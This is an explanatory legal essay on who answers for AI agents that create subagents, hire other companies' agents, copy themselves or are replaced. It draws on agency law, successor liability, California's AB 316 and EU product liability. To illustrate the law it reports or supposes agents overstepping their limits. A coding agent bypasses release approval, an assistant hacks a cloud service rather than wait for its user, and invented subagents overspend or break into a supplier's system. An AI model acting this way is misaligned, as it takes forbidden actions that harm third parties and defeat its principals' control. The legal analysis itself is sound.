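# Assigning responsibility for AI agents that create, hire or are replaced by other agents

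## How one AI agent gives rise to another, and what has to be assigned

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A typical agent combines a large language model, which plans the steps, with software tools that carry them out, such as a web browser, a database connection or a payment account. Companies use agents to write programs, answer customers and buy goods. An agent may also create helpers for parts of its task, pass work to another company's agent, copy itself, or be replaced by a newer version that continues where it stopped. If money then goes missing, someone has to work out which person or company is responsible, and whether a limit on the first agent still applied to the next.

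There is little law on this, and no court seems yet to have decided whether obligations pass from one AI agent to the next. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists as open questions whether an AI agent may delegate to other agents, human or artificial, and who should be liable when harm occurs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent broadly enough to include one that another agent has made, even by copying itself. It argues that the technical protocols agents use to communicate can establish that an agent was authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

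### Four relations between agents

One agent can give rise to another in four ways that matter for responsibility, and lawyers have no established names for them. The four differ mainly in who runs the new agent and whether the old one keeps running. An agent that creates, copies or hires another is a *parent agent*.

A *subagent* is an agent that a parent agent creates to do part of its task under its direction. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a manual page for the company's coding agent Codex, defines one as "a delegated agent that Codex starts to handle a specific task". In March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) listed seven coding tools that support subagents. *Create custom subagents*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes how they work in its coding agent, Claude Code. The main agent writes a message summarising the job. The subagent normally starts with that message and none of the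 earlier conversation, does the work, and returns a summary. By default a subagent can create subagents of its own, down to three layers below the main conversation, and 20 can run at once, with no cap on the total over a session. In an ordinary interactive session the user gets back only the top layer's summary.

A *hired agent* already exists, and a different person or company runs it. The parent agent only gives it work, paid or unpaid. Many such handoffs go through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard under which an agent publishes a description of its abilities, called an "agent card", that other agents read before they delegate. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes a large example, in which Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, passes long-running tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect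 to phone assistants in this way. In a marketplace that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched in June 2026, agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

A *copy* is a duplicate of an agent that runs alongside the original. Claude Code's /fork command, for example, duplicates a whole session into a new one in the background. An agent can be both a copy and a subagent. Claude Code can also start a "forked" subagent, which inherits the parent's entire conversation, instructions and tools but reports back when it has finished. Starting several agents from one request is similar, except that none of them is the original. OpenAI began offering this to some ChatGPT Pro subscribers on 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users*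 (2026).

Agents that start out alike tend to act alike. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. The name did no harm, but a wrong payment that one copy makes is a payment that its siblings may make too. (How many agents a set of copies amounts to is a puzzle of its own.)

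A *successor agent* takes over the work of an earlier agent, which then stops. This happens in full when a company retires one agent and hands its memory, accounts and unfinished business to another. Claude Code provides a partial present-day example. If the model behind a subagent becomes unavailable and the user has set up substitutes, Claude Code switches the subagent to the first substitute that accepts the request, and the work continues. The final report opens with a warning that the agent changed models. An engineer doesn't need to decide whether this is one agent with a new model or a second agent finishing the first one's job, but a court might have to.

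### The people who might answer

A legal person is a human being, or a body such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An AI agent is not a legal person. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), records the views of more than 20 members of the country's legal community. They agreed on this point and held that nobody can meaningfully hold an agent accountable for harm. When an agent does as it was told, the paper argues, existing legal doctrines can "look through" it to whoever gave the instructions.

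In cases involving simpler software, courts and tribunals have looked to the people and companies behind it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical fault. The Singapore court had to decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, so it asked what that side's programmer had known when writing the program. It let the trades stand. IMDA considers it an open question whether that reasoning applies to AI agents, which may make choices that no programmer contemplated.

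The word "agent" can mislead here because it has a different meaning in law, where an agent is someone who acts for another, the "principal". The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative statement of the American rules that Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, so an AI agent cannot be a party to one. Agency law can serve as a model for the relation between a company and its software, but it does not apply to the software directly.

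A claimant might seek payment from four main parties. The *user* gives the agent a task. The *deployer* is the person or company that puts the agent to work and sets its authority. The *developer* trains or builds the AI system. If the parent agent has hired another agent, the fourth party is the *owner of the hired agent*, who is that agent's deployer. IMDA divides the roles further, listing separately those who supply the model, the tools, the building platform and the finished system, but warns that the categories are not strictly separate. One company can fill several roles, and a person who installs an agent on a home computer is both user and deployer.

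The Singapore group did not agree on how to divide the burden. Some members expected less of developers, who cannot foresee every risk because their models serve so many purposes, and more of the deployer, who knows the job at hand. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model's behavior. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026, after incidents including the one at the AI company Hugging Face in July, is testing what safeguards a developer owes the public. A contract is the obvious way to assign responsibility to the owner of a hired agent. In *Your agents are leaving the building* (Grannis, 2026), Google Cloud technologist John Abel advises companies to treat another firm's agent like any other contracted service. A contract works between the two firms but does little for an outsider who suffers the loss, because ordinarily only the parties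 to a contract can enforce it.

The law may not always make someone pay for harm done by an agent. Negligence, the usual route for an injured outsider, requires a failure to take reasonable care. The Singapore group worried that the victim may bear the loss if everyone took sensible precautions and the agent still did harm in a way that nobody foresaw. Strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, would cover some of these cases but risks open-ended claims. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defects in AI systems that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026.

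*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) goes further and argues for aiming legal consequences at the agents themselves. It compares an agent to an employee who turns violent at work. If the law could pursue only the employer, it would miss the one person who knew of the plan and could easily have stopped it. The paper proposes an "algorithmic corporation", which AI systems would run and which could own property, make contracts and be sued. No country has made this law. Identifiable humans would still own each corporation and could be held responsible for harm that they could reasonably have averted.

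### Accountability, permissions and monitoring

When one agent gives rise to another, three things may or may not carry over to the new one. *Accountability* is about who pays or is sanctioned. *Permissions* are what the new agent may do, including which systems it may open and how much it may spend. An agent exercises its permissions through *credentials*, digital proofs that let it use a system, spend money or act in someone's name. *Monitoring* is about who watches the new agent and what record remains.

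In practice these parts are easily separated, though people tend to speak of them together ("the new agent takes over"). Suppose a small firm looks after a client's customer database, and a programmer there asks Claude Code to remove duplicate entries. Claude Code gives the job to one of its built-in subagents, which deletes live accounts by mistake. The client notices seven weeks later.

Claude Code's built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them, and the general-purpose subagent has tools that can change files as well as read them. Anthropic's documentation explains that Claude Code deletes subagent transcripts after 30 days unless someone changes the setting, so the firm has lost the best evidence of what happened. Using subagents did not change the firm's duties to its client, so it may still have to pay.

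Subagents in OpenAI's Codex inherit the parent's sandbox by default, meaning the technical limits on what the agent can access. OpenAI says that choices the user makes during a session also carry over, even where the subagent's own settings file has different defaults. A user who loosens the controls on the parent therefore loosens them on the subagents it starts afterwards.

Sometimes one agent hands a task to another without the information that should go with it. Engineers at the data company Eon put three specialist agents behind the A2A standard, and Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, reports that the handoff did not include the identity of the person asking. A specialist agent therefore cannot tell from the handoff alone what that person was entitled to see. The handoff also included too little about the origin of an answer for a second person to check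 it. Schifter would choose A2A again despite these gaps.

Lacking permission might not stop an agent. A member of the Singapore group described a coding agent that had fixed a fault and needed approval for the release from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. If the fix had broken something, the lack of approval would have proved that the agent went too far, but an injured customer would not have known from that whom to sue.

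### A freight company and its buying agent

An invented case combines these problems. A freight company lets a buying agent, agent A, spend up to $50,000 a month. (Monthly ceilings are a common limit. The Google Cloud group in Grannis uses one to illustrate the bounds within which an agent might act alone.) Agent A creates five subagents and hires agent C, which another company runs. After agent A makes a wrong payment to a supplier, the freight company bars it from dealing with that supplier. Later the freight company replaces agent A with agent D, which receives A's memory, credentials and customers, and agent A stops. A loss of $200,000 follows.

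The loss is four times the monthly limit, so if it consists of money spent, one month's buying within the limit cannot account for it. But if each of the five subagents held the full limit and agent A kept its own, the six together could spend $300,000 in a month without any of them exceeding its limit.

The case raises at least these questions:

- Did the $50,000 limit cover agent A and its subagents together, or each of them separately? Did agent D begin with a fresh allowance?
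- If a subagent made the bad purchase, does the freight company answer exactly as if agent A had made it?
- If agent C caused the loss, who pays: the freight company, C's owner or both? Does it matter how closely agent A directed the work?
- Did the bar on the supplier bind the subagents, agent C and agent D? Agent D has A's memory, but the bar may have sat in A's settings.
- Is agent D the successor of agent A because it has the same memory, because it serves the same customers, or because the same company runs it? What if it uses a different developer's model?
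- What if the freight company brought in agent D in order to be rid of the bar? What if agent A had never stopped, and the two ran side by side?
- Who was watching each agent, and can anyone now show which of them made which payment, and on whose authority?
- The freight company is there throughout. Does a claimant need to care which agent acted, or does that matter only once the company has sold the business, run out of money or tried to pass the loss to someone else?

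Company law is a plausible place to look for answers because it has long dealt with actors that people can create, split, merge and dissolve at will. A firm in debt can transfer its trucks and customers to a new firm and close, and courts have developed rules, called *successor liability*, on when the new firm must answer for the old one's debts and wrongs. Arbel and colleagues similarly describe AI systems as things that can copy, split, merge and vanish, and they count corporate law and agency law among the existing tools for tying an act to the person behind it. They compare hiding behind a crowd of agents to evade responsibility with setting up subsidiaries of subsidiaries, but they reckon that starting another agent is millions of times easier than manufacturing a corporate identity. Successor liability can help only with agents A and D, where the first actor has gone. While agent A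 is still there, directing subagents or hiring agent C, the closer model is agency law, with its rules on *vicarious liability*: liability for another's wrong because of one's relation to the wrongdoer, such as employer to employee. Both bodies of law are settled for people and companies, but applying them to AI agents is an argument by analogy. One weakness of the analogy is that the old and new firms are both legal persons that can hold assets, while agents A and D are not, so finding that D is A's successor would still leave open which person has to pay.

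## Subagents created for the parent agent's own task

Agency law has long had rules for an agent who brings in a helper. The rules concern people and organisations, so applying them to software has to be justified, and lawyers disagree about how. In the United States, the usual statement of the rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Courts need not follow a Restatement, but a post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) describes the three Restatements of Agency, the first from 1933, as a substantial influence on agency law.

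### When a human agent appoints another

The starting point is the old maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that someone who holds a delegated task may not delegate it again. The reason is that the principal chose this particular agent, perhaps for skill or honesty. Kolt gives two exceptions from the Restatement. An agent may appoint a subagent if the agent reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that the principal consents. An agent may also do so in an emergency, when the agent cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests.

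Section 3.15 of the Restatement defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do what the agent agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and the subagent is an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent. Suppose a farmer asks a broker to sell a tractor. With the farmer's consent, the broker passes the job to a second broker, who carelessly sells the tractor for half its value. The farmer can hold the first broker responsible.

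If the second broker also misleads the buyer, the first broker's responsibility to the buyer depends on whether the first broker had authority to appoint the second. Under section 2351 of California's Civil Code, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent is not responsible to third parties for the subagent's acts. Under section 2350, if the first broker had no authority to appoint anybody, that broker becomes the second broker's principal, and the farmer has no connection with the second broker.

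When a manager hires a clerk for the company, the Restatement calls the two "coagents" because both work for the company, and the manager does not guarantee the clerk's conduct. An AI parent agent that starts subagents on its deployer's account is arguably more like this manager than like the broker, since the deployer pays for the subagents and supplies their access. Under either comparison, an injured outsider would look to the deployer for redress.

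A stronger rule applies to employees. Under section 7.07, an employer is vicariously liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages. An employee here is an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done, so the rule does not usually cover independent contractors. An act falls outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Disobedience alone doesn't put an act outside the scope. For example, a delivery driver who disobeys orders by speeding to finish the round on time is still doing the employer's work.

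Under section 7.07, an employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing however careful the employer was. A claimant relying on section 7.05 must prove that the harm resulted from the principal's own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent.

### Why the rules do not reach software

All these rules assume that the agent is a person. The Restatement's definition of a person covers human beings, governments, and organisations or other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement's commentary treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument, even if the user did not anticipate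 the malfunction. So a "subagent" in a software manual is not a subagent under section 3.15, which can apply to it only by analogy.

This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants a deployer to answer for its AI agents as an employer answers for its staff. The argument against such liability goes like this:

1. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort.
2. To commit a tort is to breach a legal duty.
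3. The law imposes duties only on persons, and an AI agent is not a person.
4. An AI agent therefore cannot commit a tort, and its deployer has no tort to answer for.

In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) takes the problem seriously. He quotes an earlier piece he co-wrote that compares telling an AI to follow the law, as it now stands, with telling a cow to. The premises seem to describe current American law correctly, but the argument leaves out a second obstacle. Section 7.07 defines an employee as a kind of agent, and only a person can be an agent, so even if the AI owed duties, a court would have to stretch the word "employee" to cover it.

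The conclusion removes only vicarious liability. A claimant can still sue on a contract, argue that the deployer was itself negligent, or in some places sue the manufacturer of a defective product. Losing vicarious liability matters when the deployer took reasonable care but its agent still did something that would have been a tort if a human had done it. A company that hires carefully still has to pay when its clerk defrauds a customer in the course of the job, but it might not have to pay when an AI agent it set up carefully does the same. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who object to this kind of result on the grounds that people should not get a lighter duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

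Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is less worried, arguing that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs only targeted changes. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure what a treatment did for the patient. He would also classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law generally requires no proof of fault. If he is right, fewer claimants would need vicarious liability. But a claim about training data is against the developer, and a subagent may do harm because the parent agent wrote it bad instructions, even if the training data was adequate.

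### Instrument, imaginary human or bearer of duties

The simplest reply to the argument is to treat the AI agent as the deployer's instrument. The subagent's acts then count as the deployer's own, so nobody has to establish that the subagent itself committed a wrong. This fits the Restatement, and it works well when the subagent does as it was told. It also extends easily to a chain of agents. If agent A is the deployer's tool, so is any subagent that agent A starts, and there is no person in between who could be blamed instead.

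People do not answer for everything their tools do. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning is ordinarily not negligent. The instrument theory attributes the subagent's act to the deployer, but it does not show that the deployer was careless, as a negligence claim requires. O'Keefe and colleagues also doubt that "tool" is the right word. They write that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but that if a knife could tell that someone meant to kill with it and could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

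Another reply is to leave the AI agent without legal status and judge its conduct by an objective standard, which is whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. O'Keefe calls this the "Fictive Approach". It needs no new legal category, and he thinks it matches what people usually mean when they say that an AI broke the law. Lawyers already reason this way when they call the King of England's acts lawful or unlawful, although he may be immune from prosecution. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which O'Keefe and his co-authors cite, would have used this test to make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to outsiders if the model's conduct would have been negligence or an intentional tort in an adult human of sound mind.

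O'Keefe's main objection is that the comparison gets harder as agents become less like people. His examples include agents that copy themselves and delegate tasks to the copies, reason almost perfectly about what the copies are thinking, or erase their own memory. No human can do these things, yet a judge would have to ask whether a human who did them had acted reasonably. Subagents are an early case of this problem, because it is hard to say how a reasonable person would supervise five duplicates of herself who work at the same time and are likely to make the same mistake.

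Some torts also depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, requires that the wrongdoer knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that even with humans, courts normally infer knowledge from outward facts because they cannot observe it directly. They suggest that a court might treat an AI agent as knowing whatever information it received while in use. The agent's instructions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, would be evidence of its intent. IMDA's working group was more cautious about using the chain of thought, because it may not accurately record how the model reached its decision.

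A rule that an agent knows what it has received would produce odd results for subagents. A Claude Code subagent normally sees only its parent's summary of the job, so the parent may "know" that an invoice is false while the subagent that pays it does not. For human agents, according to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law post, the law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows if the knowledge relates to the agent's duties. Extended by analogy to AI agents, this rule would stop a deployer from benefiting because one of its agents had not passed a fact to another.

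O'Keefe prefers to change premise 3 by giving AI agents real legal duties. *Law-Following AI*, which he co-wrote, calls an entity with duties a "legal actor". To make an AI agent a legal actor, the law would have to recognize that it can take actions of its own and impose duties on it, but would not have to grant it any rights. The paper argues that an entity can have rights without comparable duties, or duties without rights. The law already protects young children and people in comas while expecting little of them. The paper acknowledges that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and rejects it as a model. It argues instead that the law can sensibly impose duties on an entity that can reason about the law and adjust its behavior accordingly. It would also require the people behind AI agents to design them to obey the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as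 government.

Critics worry that attributing acts to an AI lets its makers escape responsibility. The paper replies that developers and users would keep their own responsibility, and that the real danger is a new class of actors with no duties. Its proposal would supply the missing tort but not the money for damages, because an agent with duties but no rights owns nothing. Nor would it make the agent an "employee" under section 7.07, so a legislature or court would have to add a rule that the deployer pays. A legislature could also adopt only that rule, making deployers liable for any conduct that would be a tort if a human employee did it, without settling the legal status of AI agents.

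### What courts and legislatures have decided

The best-known decisions did not need to settle these questions. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a traveller relied on a chatbot's statement that the airline would grant a bereavement discount after the flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that the airline owed the customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Because the tribunal found the airline itself at fault, it did not need to decide whether the chatbot had committed a wrong. The decision is good evidence that a company cannot disclaim responsibility for its software, but it is not an example of vicarious liability and does not bind other courts.

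*Mobley v Workday* is easier to misread, because the "agent" in it is a company, Workday, and not its software. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, alleges that Workday's software discriminated against him and others when employers used it to screen applications. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, since they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. The judge decided only that Mobley had alleged enough to continue, not that anyone had discriminated. For AI agents, the ruling suggests that a supplier whose software takes over a legally regulated function may be subject to that regulation too. IMDA's working group raised this possibility, citing the case, in the list of parties annexed to its paper.

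Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316, passed in 2025, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains the concern that AI systems can behave in ways developers and deployers cannot foresee, so courts may struggle with rules that depend on foreseeability and blame.

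Under AB 316, defendants may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, according to a June 2026 overview by the law firm Baker McKenzie. A deployer in California can no longer argue in its defense that the subagent acted on its own, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the subagent did. In practice, the two arguments may sound similar. The statute creates no new duty and does not turn an AI agent's act into a tort, so the claimant still has to prove every element of a claim against a person. Another firm, Baker Botts, thinks the statute only makes explicit what courts were likely to conclude anyway.

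AB 316 probably covers subagents. Its definition of AI, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, includes machine-based systems that vary in their level of autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs. Even if no employee started the subagent that did the damage, the deployer used the system that started it, and the statute's word "used" seems broad enough to cover that. No court appears to have ruled on this.

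American law is clearer on contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" was involved in making it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Baker McKenzie considers the definition of an electronic agent broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Courts must still decide the hard question of when an agent's action is attributable to the person to be bound.

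The Singapore group reached a similar view of the common law as a whole. It discussed agency law only briefly and concentrated on contract and tort, which a majority thought could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. Members were more worried about proof, because a claimant may have to show which of several companies caused a failure inside a system that none of them fully understands. Suggestions included record-keeping requirements and legal presumptions in the claimant's favor.

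IMDA's paper tests how negligence would apply to an invented user called Alice. She asks a personal-assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight, and tells it to check with her before any sensitive step. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud service that stores it is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the service. The hack causes further downtime and exposes other customers' files. The agent's written reasoning shows that it thought it should consult Alice about the hack, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. The group found nobody who would be easy to hold liable, because Alice had taken precautions, the browser tool had worked correctly, and the company that supplied the agent might owe no duty of care to strangers. Everyone involved might have taken reasonable care.

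Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle than it appears, because negligence law generally requires that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not exactly how it would happen. In the group's example, a company that deploys a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent may cause financial loss. Some members went further, arguing that unpredictable behaviour is itself foreseeable because everyone now knows that AI agents are unpredictable. That argument goes too far if it makes a deployer liable for any harm whatsoever, and the group recognised that a court would still need a defined type of harm.

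The European Union relies on its revised Product Liability Directive, which now expressly covers software. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, the date it starts to apply. Private parties normally cannot sue each other under a directive until national law implements it, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for its legislation.

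Businesses will get little from the directive in any case, because only natural persons can claim compensation. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and loss of data that is not for professional use. The directive does not cover money that a subagent wastes. A consumer would have a stronger claim if a defective agent destroyed their family photographs. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided that the consumer shows it is likely.

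### When an AI agent may create subagents

Besides liability to outsiders, agency law covers the relationship between the principal and the agents, and Kolt asks how this part of the law should work for AI. When should an AI agent have authority to appoint a subagent? May it appoint a human, as the language model GPT-4 did when researchers used it to recruit an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out? Must a subagent disclose what it finds only to the agent that created it, or also to the human principal? What should it do if their interests conflict, given that the human may know much less than the parent agent? Kolt thinks the two exceptions to the old maxim could possibly be adapted to AI agents, but that existing agency law is unlikely to answer all these questions.

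The consent exception covers the ordinary case fairly well. A company that installs a coding agent whose manual describes subagents as a normal feature has probably consented to them, at least in normal numbers and for the task in hand. It is harder to infer consent to several hundred subagents, or to the agent paying strangers for help. Kolt also notes that the exception depends on what the agent reasonably "believes", and that it is controversial whether an AI agent believes anything. A court could avoid the question by asking what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood from the deployer's settings and instructions.

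The emergency exception applies only if the agent cannot reach its principal and needs to act to protect the principal's interests. The agent in Alice's case reasoned that it could not reach her and that time was short, but preventing a missed class hardly meets the second condition. The exception also does not cover an agent that creates extra subagents overnight because nobody is awake to approve them, if the work can wait until morning.

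Under section 3.15, a human subagent is an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent, and so owes duties to both. By analogy, an AI subagent designed to follow the same rule would not hide a serious problem from the principal merely because its parent's summary left it out.

### The freight company's five subagents

In the freight example, agent A may spend up to $50,000 a month and has created five subagents. Suppose it gives each of them $10,000 and something to buy. The subagent in charge of tyres is told to stay within its $10,000 but orders $30,000 worth from a supplier.

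A human buyer who did this would have broken the duty, in section 8.09 of the Restatement, to act only within the authority given. The freight company might still have to pay. Under *apparent authority*, a principal is bound if the supplier reasonably believed that the buyer had authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. A company that has opened an account with the supplier and paid for orders of this size before has given the supplier good reason to believe this. The supplier never saw the $10,000 limit, which agent A had set. Because a program is not legally an agent, a court would have to reason by analogy or treat the order as the company's own, but it would probably hold the company to the order. Under the E-SIGN Act, the company could not refuse to pay merely because software had placed the order.

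Suppose the fuel subagent, told only to compare prices, breaks into a supplier's ordering system to read its price list and puts the system out of action for a day. If a human employee had done this, the freight company would very likely be liable under section 7.07, even if it had forbidden hacking and supervised the employee well. The employee was trying to get the prices the company wanted, so the break-in served the employer's purpose.

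If the subagent is an AI, the supplier cannot rely on section 7.07 as it stands. It would have to prove that the freight company was careless, for example because it let agent A create subagents with no technical limits on the systems they could enter. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which may limit the supplier's claim. In California the company could not defend itself by saying that the subagent had acted autonomously, though it could argue that it had no reason to expect a price comparison to lead to a break-in. The supplier would reply that software agents are known to disrupt other people's systems, and that the exact way it happened does not matter. Neither side would need to argue this point under a rule that made deployers answer for AI agents as they do for employees.

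If agent A were a human broker, it would be responsible to the freight company for the tyre subagent's overspending, and the company could recover its loss from the broker. Agent A has no money, so the company must bear the loss itself or try to recover it from the developer, whose contract may well exclude liability. For the same reason, a court should hesitate to apply the rule in section 2350 of California's Civil Code to AI agents. Under that section, if agent A had no authority to create subagents, it would be their principal and the freight company would have no connection with them, so the supplier would have a claim only against a program. It would be better to treat agent A's authority to create a subagent as a question between the freight company and the developer, with no effect on what the company owes to an outsider.

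## Agents hired from another company

In the freight example, agent A hires agent C, which belongs to a different company. That gives a claimant another company to sue, perhaps one with insurance. Hiring C, unlike creating a subagent, also brings in the rule that someone who hires an outside business is usually not liable for its wrongs. The contractor would legally be C's owner, so the rule can apply to the two companies without treating software as anybody's agent. Unusually, nobody at the freight company chose the contractor.

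### The independent-contractor rule

An independent contractor is a person or business that does a job for someone else but controls how it does the work. In 2021 a dealer in prefabricated sheds hired a haulage company to deliver one that was 14 feet wide. As the truck passed through roadworks in Malone, New York, the shed struck and severely injured a construction worker. In *Deitrich v Binghamton Road Electric, LLC* (2026), four of five judges in New York's Appellate Division held that the dealer was not liable for any negligence by the haulage company. The usual reason for not holding the hirer liable is that it has no right to control how the contractor works, as California's highest court explained in *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993), which the legal research site Alexi quotes.

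An agent that sends another company's agent a goal and waits for the result looks like an ordinary customer of a contractor. If agent A instead dictated every step, a claimant could argue that the freight company controlled the work and should answer for it as an employer would. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies a similar test to people and the AI agents they use, comparing the relationship to hiring a contractor when the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. The Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes a similar difficulty already facing freight brokers, who hire trucking companies on behalf of shippers and have to oversee them properly without controlling their operations.

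A New York appeals court sorted the exceptions to this rule into three groups in a decision, reproduced on FindLaw, about a patient's fall. A hirer may be liable if it was careless in selecting, instructing or supervising the contractor, if the work was especially dangerous, or if the hirer had a duty it could not delegate.

The exception for dangerous work will seldom help a person harmed by a hired AI agent. The modern version, which the *Deitrich* court quoted, covers only activities that are not in common use and that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The court held that hauling an oversized load did not qualify, because a careful driver could have avoided the accident. AI agents sometimes cause harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, as the exception requires, but the harm is mostly financial and the agents are in common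 use.

Non-delegable duties are more promising, at least for customers. The FJA Journal (2017), a Florida lawyers' magazine, describes a case where a contractor damaged the plaintiff's home while removing a tree. The court held the defendants liable for the contractor's negligence because they had promised the plaintiff that they would do the work. If the freight company promises a customer to store goods at a certain temperature and leaves the arrangements to agent C, it likewise cannot avoid responsibility for spoiled goods by blaming C's owner. Someone who is not a party to the contract would need another basis for a claim.

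### Careless selection when nobody selects

In 2017 a truck hit Shawn Montgomery's vehicle on an Illinois highway, and he lost part of his leg. The truck belonged to a company that federal regulators had rated only "conditional", citing its drivers' qualifications, its maintenance and its crash rate. Montgomery sued C.H. Robinson, the broker that had hired the company, for negligent hiring, as Nilan Johnson's *Supreme Court Opens Freight Brokers to Negligent-Hiring Claims* recounts. In May 2026 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that federal law does not block such claims under state law, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules freight brokers can be held liable* (2026). The Court's judgment, *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the broker had been careless. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2026) notes that two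 justices stressed reasonable vetting and the need for a close causal link as limits on brokers' liability.

States also differ on whether to recognise the claim. In 1995 Indiana's highest court wrote only that several states had accepted it (*Bagley v. Insight Communications Co., LP*, Justia). Where states recognise the claim, it seems the best fit for an agent that hires in milliseconds, because it concerns the hirer's own carelessness. The claimant does not have to show that the freight company's software committed a tort.

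Responsibility still depends on somebody having been careless, and nobody at the freight company had ever heard of agent C. The natural place to look for carelessness is the company's setup of agent A, when someone decided, or failed to decide, which marketplaces A could hire from, what checks it had to make and how much it could commit. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) advises freight brokers to set a reasonable policy for selecting carriers and to document their vetting. A company whose agent hires for it could do the same and write the policy into the agent's settings.

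Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, think a person who carelessly chooses the first AI agent may be liable for negligent selection, but that negligent supervision is the likelier claim once that agent starts choosing others. The difference matters when problems build up over time. A company with a sensible hiring policy in January may still be careless in March if it has seen agent C fail twice and still lets agent A hire it.

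The speed of hiring probably doesn't help the freight company. A check that would take an employee an hour may take software less than a second, so there is less excuse for omitting it. A claimant will find it harder to show that a check would have found anything. The trucking company in *Montgomery* had a public safety rating, but an agent card is only the agent's own published description of itself. Reputation scores could help, although *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The claim should fail if nothing available at the time would have deterred a careful hirer.

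A careful hirer may also hire a contractor that cannot pay damages. In *King v. Lens Creek* (1996), published online by the West Virginia Judiciary (2023), the state's highest court held that a contractor's financial position is not part of the competence a hirer must check. Under that rule, the freight company would not be careless merely for hiring agent C when its owner had no assets or insurance.

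### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and his co-authors want contracts to settle responsibility before anything goes wrong. In their basic scheme, liability passes along a delegation chain one link at a time. If agent A hires agent B, which hires agent C, and C's mistake causes a loss, A's side claims from B's side under their agreement. B's side is liable even though C made the mistake, but it can then try to recover the loss from C's side.

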